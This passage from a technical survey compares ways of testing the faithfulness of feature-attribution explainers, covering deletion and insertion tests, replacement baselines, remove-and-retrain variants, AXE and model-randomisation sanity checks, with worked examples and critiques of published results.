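| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The gradient scores perfectly when only one feature is removed, and worst when both are removed together. The last row is the attribution that minimises the average error over all three removals, so it must score best in the last column. None of the earlier explainers produced it.

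### Strange inputs

The off-distribution objection applies to every score described so far, because each requires the model to process inputs unlike its training data. A class score may fall because the removed region contained the evidence, or because the training data had no photographs with squares of noise in them.

Comparing the result with removal in random order helps a little. If noise lowered the class score by the same amount wherever it fell, the comparison would cancel that effect. But noise in one solid block may disturb a network differently from the same amount scattered across the picture. Two heatmaps could then get different scores because of their shapes, even if the regions they marked were equally important.

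An "empty" image isn't necessarily empty for the network, either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) gave a network images made up entirely of a replacement value, such as grey or noise. For most replacement values, the network still confidently predicted some class. They also cite an argument by Hase, Xie and Bansal that a model's output on unusual inputs depends partly on the random numbers its training started from. People who ask for an explanation don't expect those numbers to affect it.

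One remedy is to replace the removed feature with a realistic value, but this can restore the information that the removal was meant to take out. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing absent features without regard to the rest of the input from averaging over the values they usually take, given the rest. Suppose two binary columns are always equal and the model uses only the first. At $(1, 1)$, setting the first column to 0 creates a row that never occurs. Inferring the first column from the second avoids this, but the inferred value is 1 again, so the output doesn't change and the only feature the model uses appears irrelevant.

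Picard and colleagues describe the same problem with photographs. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generative model that fills in the removed snow will paint more of it, so the class score stays high and a correct heatmap gets a poor score. If a heatmap marks the dog instead, the generative model replaces the dog with snow, adding to the evidence the classifier uses.

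### How the replacement value changes the ranking

The choice of replacement value affects some explainers' scores more than others. Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacement values on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 network for ImageNet photographs. The values included black, average colours, several kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and versions that kept part of the image's frequency content. The ranking by deletion changed greatly from one value to another, so a researcher could make a favoured explainer look better by choosing a suitable replacement.

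The ranking by insertion was much more stable on this network, though less so on a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues aren't reassured by this stability, because they suggest that insertion mostly rewards explainers that quickly make a strange image recognisable, whatever replaces the removed features. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by comparing the network's internal activity on that image with its activity on the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal.

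The figure for deletion is less encouraging than it seems. The deletion curve is highest at the start, when the photograph is almost intact, so most of the area under it lies there, and that part is nearly the same for every explainer. Differences between explainers appear once the class score has begun to fall, and by then the image may no longer be normal.

The ranking can change even for a linear model. For example, $f = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ outputs 1.6 at $(1, 3)$. The table shows the outputs after the first and second removals, and their total. A lower total is a better deletion score.

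| What removal does | Removing x₁ first | Removing x₂ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the feature to 0 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | x₂ first |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | 1.25 + 1.1 = 2.35 | 1.45 + 1.1 = 2.55 | x₁ first |
| Raises it by 0.5 | 1.95 + 2.1 = 4.05 | 1.75 + 2.1 = 3.85 | x₂ first |

When removed features are set to zero, the best order follows the contributions, 0.7 and 0.9. Picard and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, RISE and two similar explainers are then optimal for any linear model. They also claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when removal adds random noise between 0 and 1, but the proof of that claim has a sign error. This noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, as in the last row, so the best order starts with the smallest coefficient. The claim would be correct for noise between −1 and 0. Their broader conclusion, that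 the best order depends on what removal does, still holds.

Blücher and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable ranking. Picard and colleagues tested this with 10 replacement values and 12 explainers and found that the combined score was still unstable. They believe the earlier result looked better because Blücher and colleagues used replacement values that removed little information.

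Their own remedy is a replacement image made for each network. If $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer for image $x$, they search for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert h(x) \rVert^2 ,$$

so that the last layer receives as close to nothing as possible. To keep the image reasonably natural, they give it the average frequency content of the dataset. The resulting images vary widely between networks, which supports the idea that no single colour is empty for all of them. The new images struck a better balance than the older replacement values, removing more information while staying closer to the training data.

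That makes them a promising choice, but a better balance doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of explainers is correct. Also, an image that is empty as a whole may not be empty when a small patch of it appears in the middle of a photograph.

### Explainers that use the same perturbations as the test

The attribution $(2/3, 2/3)$ had the lowest infidelity because it minimised the error that the score measures. Rawal and colleagues object that criteria of this kind generally favour whichever explainer uses the same perturbations. They show that LIME is the best possible explainer when the errors are squared and the perturbations are random noise around the input. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the best attribution becomes the gradient. If perturbations instead replace features with dataset averages, with suitable weights, it becomes SHAP. The 2019 infidelity paper had presented much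 the same fact as an achievement, because it unified many explainers in one framework. Both views are right about the mathematics, but in a benchmark the choice of perturbations partly determines which explainer scores best.

Rawal and colleagues also tested models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. On real data, these models decided by a protected attribute, favouring men for credit or white people in criminal justice, but LIME or SHAP named a harmless column instead. Rawal and colleagues checked whether two common scores would rate the correct explanation, which named the protected attribute, above one that named the harmless column. The first score measures how much the output changes when the most important features are perturbed, and it failed in 3 of 10 comparisons. The second perturbs the unimportant features, where a small change is good, and it failed in 7 of 10. For the credit model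 that fooled LIME, the first score was 0.148 for the harmless column and only 0.032 for the protected attribute.

Rawal and colleagues conclude that these scores are so closely aligned with LIME and SHAP that the same trick makes them fail too. Their result illustrates the off-distribution objection at least as much as it supports that conclusion. The trick works because the models behave differently on artificial rows, where they really do respond to the harmless column. There is no reason to expect ordinary models to switch so sharply, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the scores mislead in normal use.

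Samek and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. One of them, Sebastian Bach, had led the work that introduced LRP, and LRP won their comparison. They reply that region perturbation assumes only that a heatmap should rank regions by relevance, while LRP is based on a separate principle, that the scores must add up to the same total at every layer. They think the test was slightly unfair to LRP, because LRP treats a class score of zero as complete uncertainty and the networks had not been trained to give zero that meaning.

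The defence is convincing for LRP, which never alters the input. It would be much weaker for RISE, which, like the deletion test, covers parts of an image and records the class score. Even a test that doesn't favour LRP in particular can be unfair to the gradient. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, while region perturbation overwrites whole squares, so the sensitivity heatmaps were scored on something they don't measure. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". Their result is good evidence that LRP finds regions whose destruction lowers the class score, but weaker evidence that the gradient misdescribes the network.

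### Keeping the amount of text equal

Removal tests for language models have run into a further problem. To avoid cutting words out completely, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise replaces the numbers that represent the word with zeros. Let $D_0$ be the change in the model's next-word probabilities when every word becomes zeros, $D_{\text{keep}}$ the change when words survive with probability $s_i$, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ the change when they disappear with probability $s_i$. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

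$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0},$$

and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that an explainer can raise its soft sufficiency by giving every word a high score, because more words are then kept and the output changes less. On film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random attributions came second of eight methods. They scored 0.132 and kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients scored 0.089 and kept 18. Only Huang and Chan's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, did better than random, scoring 0.138 and keeping 62 words.

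Their correction raises all of an explainer's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi ,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For two words with scores 0.81 and 0.09, the average is 0.45. With $\alpha = 1/2$ the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, and their order stays the same. Every explainer now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

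After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both the Llama model and a Mistral model of similar size, as they should. Comprehensiveness still didn't clearly separate them from real explainers, because random attributions averaged higher than three of the eight explainers on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan report that explainers generally outperformed random attributions only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, but they can't tell whether the models needed more context to do the task or the explainers ranked the top words wrongly.

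Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, its average over the other four is 0.55, compared with 0.57 for the model's raw attention weights. Its score on the yes-or-no questions was 2.398, meaning that removing the words it named disturbed the output more than twice as much as removing everything. This suggests the altered inputs were themselves affecting the model, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that their inputs may still differ from natural text.

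They also offer a version of the test that keeps the model's attention as it was for the original text. A language model normally redistributes its attention when words are removed, so the change in output reflects both the lost words and the shift in attention. Fixing the attention isolates the effect of losing the words' content, but it makes the test narrower, since redistributing attention is part of how the model would really respond.

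### Removing features inside a model

Researchers can also run removal tests on a model's internal activity. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express one layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features correspond to recognisable topics or sentiments. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions identify the features that affect a model's behaviour.

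Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They trained two classifiers on these features, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They then explained the classifiers' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. To test the attributions, they set a feature inside GPT-2 to zero (ablation) or added a fixed amount to it (steering), and recorded how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared the result with a run in which the autoencoder re-expressed the activity with no features changed, so that the autoencoder's own errors would not count as effects.

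For the neural classifier, the three explainers' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the steering effects were 0.20 to 0.28, and the lowest was not statistically significant. The attributions did not predict the direction of the effects, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.03. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between explainers is not evidence that the explainers are faithful.

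That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that SHAP was unfaithful, because SHAP explained the classifier while the steering tested GPT-2. A feature can help the classifier recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful", so an accurate attribution for the classifier can fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because they wanted to learn about the language model. Their experiment mostly tests whether attributions for such a classifier also hold for the model underneath.

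Xie and Al-Moubayed also found a flaw that could affect many removal tests. For the linear classifier, SHAP values computed for each sentence had a correlation of 0.41 with ablation effects, compared with −0.27 for SHAP values averaged over all sentences. But many features with high averages were inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. When they compared only active features, the correlation was 0.20 for the per-sentence values and 0.29 for the averages, so much of the per-sentence values' apparent success had come from separating active features from inactive ones.

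Finally, they edited 100 sentences for each of two tests. In the first, they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and SHAP ranked the features this changed above randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.79. In the second, they removed the only sentiment word from a sentence. The AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that removing a word makes small changes to many features, each too slight to detect. They therefore warn that features may carry the information even when ablating them one at a time has no effect, a warning the OR function also supports.

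## Retraining and real-data prediction as ways to avoid unnatural inputs

A photograph with added noise is off-distribution only for a model that wasn't trained on such images, so one way to avoid the problem is to train a new model on altered photographs. Another is to examine how the original model treats the real, unaltered inputs in its dataset. Both approaches test a model on the kind of input it was trained on, but they move away from the original question of what the explained model relied on.

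### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known test of the first kind, Remove and Retrain (ROAR). It has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with an average colour.
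3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, because results vary a little between runs, and do the same for other shares, from 10% to 90%.

The more accuracy falls, the better the explainer. Two controls don't use the model. One removes random pixels, and the other removes the edges found by a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.

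Hooker and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and two more specialised datasets, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the images were unlike those it was trained on, not because information was lost. This is a strong argument for retraining.

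The table gives the accuracy in per cent after retraining without the top 90% of pixels. Lower is better for the explainer.

| Pixels removed by | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing removed) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
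| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. VarGrad computes the gradient for 15 noisy copies of an image and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, did about as well as VarGrad. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, did worse than random removal.

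Hooker and colleagues conclude that the three basic explainers are no better than a random guess, but that result comes partly from how they treated signs. They ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so pixels with large negative scores were among the last removed. When they squared the scores first, so that only size counted, the same explainers did slightly better than random removal. They also write that the basic explainers did worse than random at every share of pixels removed, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation beat random removal on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed, though by less than two points.

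### A check on artificial data

To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. Each row is

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label is 1 if $z$ is positive. The list $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only those features contain $z$. All 16 contain some of the shared noise $\eta$, in proportions given by $\mathbf{d}$, and each has a little noise $\epsilon$ of its own.

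They fitted a linear model and then removed features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

The fall without retraining occurred because the original model relied on the twelve removed features. These contain no information about $z$, but they reveal $\eta$, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. A least-squares fit gives them weight for this reason. The retrained model no longer needed them, since it could cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The check confirms that ROAR finds features that are informative about the label, which in this dataset are not the same as the features the model used.

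### The retrained model is not the one explained

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they score explanations of one network by training another with the same design. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. This inference is reasonable, at least for networks of the same kind trained on the same data, but the results are harder to interpret when accuracy does not drop.

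Suppose an explainer correctly marks the copyright tag in every tagged horse photograph. ROAR removes the tags and trains a new classifier, which learns to recognise those horses by the hurdles or the animal. If the new classifier is about as accurate as the old one, ROAR gives the correct heatmaps a poor score.

The ROAR paper acknowledges that redundant features can hide importance in this way. It measures accuracy after removing different shares of the features, since accuracy should fall suddenly when the last redundant feature is removed. But that depends on the explainer ranking all the redundant features highly, and a faithful explainer of a model that used only one of them need not do so. The paper also excludes decision stumps, very simple models that ignore most of their inputs, because a random ranking can beat the best one for such models. It treats deep networks as safe because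 every feature can contribute to the output. A network can still give a feature almost no weight, though, so the difference between stumps and deep networks seems to be one of degree.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, use a small example to show how redundancy affects the scores. Two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed, so the attributions $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$ get the same result. They also object that ROAR depends on the choice of coordinates, since after a suitable rotation of the axes a single number would describe the whole difference and one removal would be enough. That matters less for heatmaps, which people read pixel by pixel. Their alternative, GOAR, gradually shifts each image in the direction opposite to its attribution,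 uses a generative model to make the result realistic again, and then retrains, so it still tests a new model.

### When the gap gives away the answer

If the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good explainer marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a flat patch of colour. The retrained network can still predict the label from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good explainer gets a bad score.

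The example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They analyse it with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

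The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which ROAR is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask by itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image, and it offsets the second. If the replacement colour is easy to recognise, the altered image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information leaked by the mask.

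The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the masks from one explainer, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. This is possible because the explainer computed each mask from the original network, so the mask can encode that network's prediction.

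Their remedy is to make the gap hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}),$$

and add a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They then compared the rankings of eight explainers under different versions of the test. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

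| Rankings compared | Single replacement colour | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a single colour, the winning explainer depended on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients came last of four related explainers in one order and first in the other. When the pixels were filled with an average of their neighbours instead, it came first in both orders.

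Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). This cut the time needed to score one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. ROAD also tests the original network, which answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model from the one it explains. But the inputs are again unlike the training data, although less so than with flat patches, and averaged neighbours, like other realistic replacements, can bring back the removed information. Agreement between the two removal orders is welcome, but both can share the same error. Rong and colleagues don't think perfect agreement is desirable, because an explainer may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

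ROAD also needs features with neighbours, so Park and colleagues regard it as a method for images only. They also describe EVAL-X, which addresses the leak by training one extra model on inputs with random pixels masked and using it to score every explainer. Random masks contain no information about the class, so this model can't learn to infer the class from the mask, but it is still a different model from the one being explained.

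### Blurring an attribution improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that ROAD does not remove. They start from the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about where it came from. Let $A$ be an attribution, $k(A)$ the same attribution after a fixed filter such as a blur, $X$ the input, and $Z$ the model and explainer that produced $A$. Then

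$$I(Z;\, k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z;\, A \mid X).$$

Blurring an attribution does not use the model, so the blurred attribution can't contain more information about the model than the original did. If blurring still improves the ROAR score, a better score is not evidence that an attribution contains more information about the model.

The proof that this can happen uses two features that are independent coin flips and a label equal to the first. The attribution is $(2, 1)$ half the time and $(1, 2)$ the other half, depending on $Z$. ROAR removes the higher-scoring feature. When that is the second feature, the label remains visible, so a retrained classifier can reach 75% accuracy overall. A filter then replaces the two scores with their sum and slightly less than their sum. Both attributions become $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$, ROAR always removes the first feature, and accuracy falls to 50%. This is the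 best possible ROAR score, even though the attribution no longer depends on the model.

Song and colleagues then tried two simple filters on real attributions, using CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and bird photographs (CUB-200). A Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that gives each pixel the highest score nearby lowered it in 74. Under ROAD the counts were 78 and 76. The counts don't reflect the size of the changes, some of which were small. Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern.

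The inequality supports less than it may appear to, because the amount of information the scores keep about the model doesn't determine how good their ranking is. Multiplying every score by −1 preserves all the information but turns the best ranking into the worst. A blur can lose information and still improve the ranking, much as averaging several noisy thermometer readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. Gradient heatmaps are known to be noisy, so some of the improvement could be real.

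Another experiment by Song and colleagues, which is harder to explain away, compared two ways of removing pixels from the bird photographs. Neither uses a model or an explainer. One removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The figures are accuracies after retraining, in per cent.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
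| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Neither the rectangle nor the scattered pixels contain any information about the network. Yet the rectangle would count as an excellent explainer and the scattered pixels as a poor one, because a network can reconstruct a bird from scattered pixels but not from the strip around a large hole. Song and colleagues found that the smoothness of an attribution also predicted its ROAR result across real explainers. A linear fit explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

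This casts doubt on VarGrad's strong result. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the other explainers removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Some of the gap between 10% and 63% on ImageNet probably reflects this difference in shape. If the two methods find the objects and a random rectangle doesn't, shape can't explain the whole gap, but ROAR has no control that would separate the effect of shape from the effect of finding the object. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of attributions alongside the scores. For explainers that mark solid regions, random regions of matching shape would also be a fairer control than random pixels.

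### Fine-tuning for graphs

In graphs, removing edges can create fragments that no training example resembled, or cut a molecule into pieces. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, adapted the retraining idea to networks that classify whole graphs. They remove the top share $t$ of the edges and then fine-tune the existing network on the reduced graphs, which means continuing its training instead of starting again. The tested model therefore at least begins as the explained one. The GInX score is the error rate afterwards,

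$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t),$$

so higher is better for the explainer. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big(\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big).$$

If the error rate rises by 0.4 when the first 10% of edges are removed, that adds 0.4 to the total. The same rise between 80% and 90% removal adds only 0.08.

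Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on 2,000 artificial graphs, each containing several copies of either a small "house" or a small grid and labelled by which shape it contained. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, removing the irrelevant edges first didn't reduce accuracy, but removing the first 10% of edges in the correct order reduced it sharply. They also used GInX to check the published answers for four other datasets. Removing the edges listed in those answers generally reduced accuracy, which is some evidence that the edges are informative to a network of this kind. In graphs made from pictures of handwritten digits, removing edges rarely reduced accuracy, perhaps because the nodes themselves carried enough information.

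When they tested the explainers, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and several others did no better than random removal, while GNNExplainer did well, which contradicts earlier rankings based on removal without fine-tuning. But on every dataset except one, random removal did about as much damage as removing the edges in the published answer. Amara and colleagues explain that random removal takes out a few informative edges, which can be enough to cause this damage. If so, a tie with random removal is weak evidence against an explainer, since the correct answer ties with it too. The artificial graphs add another complication because each has two to five copies of its motif. An explainer that marks one copy completely may leave the others for the network to use, whereas random removal damages them all.

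The results also depend on how edges are removed. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, deleting 90% of the edges in the order given by the published answer lowered accuracy by 28%. Keeping the edges but setting their weights to zero lowered it by 10%. Amara and colleagues prefer deletion because a fine-tuned network can still pass information along an edge with zero weight.

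### Predicting the model's output from real rows

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs. Their framework for tabular data, AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), rests on three principles. The first, local contextualization, is that the best-scoring explanation should not be the same for every input, which rules out using a linear model's coefficients as the answer for every row. The second, model relativism, is that the best-scoring explanation should not be the same for every model. The third, on-manifold evaluation, is that an explanation's score should stay the same if the model's behaviour changes only on inputs unlike the real data.

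AXE asks how well the features named by an explanation predict the model's output. For each row of the dataset, it works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those columns, find the $k$ rows most similar to this one.
3. Predict the model's output for this row from its outputs for those neighbours.

The score is the share of rows where the prediction is right. Repeating this for every $n$ and taking the area under the curve makes the score depend on the whole ranking.

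Rawal and colleagues illustrate it with four clusters of points centred on $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$, and a model that returns 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. If an explanation for the point $(2, 2)$ names $x_1$, the neighbours are points with similar values of $x_1$. The model returned 1 for all of them, so the prediction is correct. If the explanation names $x_2$, the neighbours come from both upper clusters. The model returned 0 for half of them, so the score is about 0.5. A score based on small perturbations of $x_1$ detects no change in the output, because $(2, 2)$ is far from the boundary at zero. Perturbations large enough to cross the boundary often land between the clusters, where there are no real data.

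As published, the AXE algorithm doesn't exclude a row from its own neighbours. With $k = 1$, a row would usually be its own nearest neighbour and even a poor explanation would look perfect, so anyone using AXE should exclude each row from its own neighbours.

The main experiment used models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. Of the two perturbation-based scores, one failed in three of the ten comparisons and the other in seven. AXE rated the correct explanation above the misleading one in all ten. For the credit model that fooled LIME, AXE gave 1.000 to the explanation naming the protected attribute and 0.680 to the one naming the harmless column. Across all ten models, the correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, and the misleading ones between 0.680 and 0.765.

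AXE gets these good results because it never shows the model the artificial rows that the deception depends on. The test is also easy for AXE, because a single column determines the model's output on real data and the harmless columns aren't closely correlated with that column.

For the diabetes prediction on which four explainers disagreed, AXE gave SHAP 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4, using four features and five neighbours. Rawal and colleagues take this to mean that SHAP is the most useful for predicting the model's behaviour. But with five neighbours, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a single patient. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't show whether body mass index raised or lowered the output, and an explanation with every sign reversed would get the same score.

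### When one column copies another

Suppose $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every row, and the model uses only $x_1$. An explanation that names $x_1$ is right and one that names $x_2$ is wrong. The distance between any two rows is the same in either column, so AXE finds the same neighbours, makes the same predictions and gives both explanations the same score. Changing $k$ or gathering more data of the same kind doesn't help.

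AXE's third principle makes this unavoidable. Take one model that uses only $x_1$ and another that uses only $x_2$. They give the same output for every real row and differ only on rows where the columns disagree, which never occur. A score that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour on such rows must treat the two models identically, so it can't favour $x_1$ for one and $x_2$ for the other. In this case, a score that satisfies the third principle can't satisfy the second, which requires it to respond to the change of model. ROAR fails too, because a retrained model switches to the remaining copy. Setting $x_1$ to 0 while leaving $x_2$ at 1 would show which column the model uses, but that input is unnatural.

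Exact copies of a column are rare, but datasets often contain close substitutes. If both columns are binary, split evenly between 0 and 1, and agree in 95% of rows, the wrong explanation scores about 0.95 given enough neighbours. AXE would have had much more trouble with the deception test if the harmless columns had been substitutes of this kind for race or sex. This could realistically happen, because an address can reveal a good deal about a person's race.

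AXE can even give the wrong explanation a higher score. For example, a model might take three independent yes-or-no symptoms, each present half the time, and return 1 if at least two are present. The table also has a column for a doctor's diagnosis, which the model never uses but which matches its output in every row. With $n = 1$, an explanation that names the diagnosis scores 1, while one that names any of the symptoms scores about 0.75, because a single symptom agrees with the majority in three quarters of cases.

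Rawal and colleagues could reply that AXE is working as intended here. They cite user studies to support the view that an explanation should help people predict what a model will do, and the diagnosis does help predict this model's output. That is a legitimate use, and AXE measures it without annotators or artificial rows. But predicting a model's output is different from finding out what the model relied on. Deleting the diagnosis column to correct a fault in the model would leave every prediction unchanged.

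## Testing whether an explanation changes when the model is randomised

Another way to test an explainer is to change the model and keep the inputs the same. If a network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers, it can no longer recognise horses, so an explanation of why it returned "horse" should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The test needs neither annotations nor replacement values, and they meant it to be run before using an explainer. It can rule an explainer out, but it can't show that one is right or rank those that pass. For example, an explainer that returned the correct attribution with every sign reversed would change exactly as much as the correct one.

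### Destroying the weights or the labels

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues compute a heatmap from a trained network, randomise the layer nearest the output, and compute the heatmap again for the same image. They work towards the input, randomising one more layer each time, until the whole network is random. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and leave the others intact. They use Inception v3, a network for ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

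The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it is more than 95% accurate on them. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If the explainer produces the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it is insensitive to the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stayed the same would not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

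They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in four ways. Two were rank correlations of the pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the heatmaps. Each measure is 1 for identical heatmaps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation output by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Their heatmaps hardly changed after weight randomisation. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation heatmaps changed but still marked most of the digit and would have looked plausible.

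Two details weaken these verdicts. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps identical when early layers were random. Guided backpropagation therefore failed less completely than it appeared to, although Sixt and colleagues also saw no change after randomising the last layer. And by SSIM, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those from guided backpropagation, so passing one method and failing the other depends on evidence other than SSIM.

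For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are 0, so their attributions are 0 whatever the weights are, and any network will produce a heatmap in the shape of the digit.

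### The edge-detector comparison

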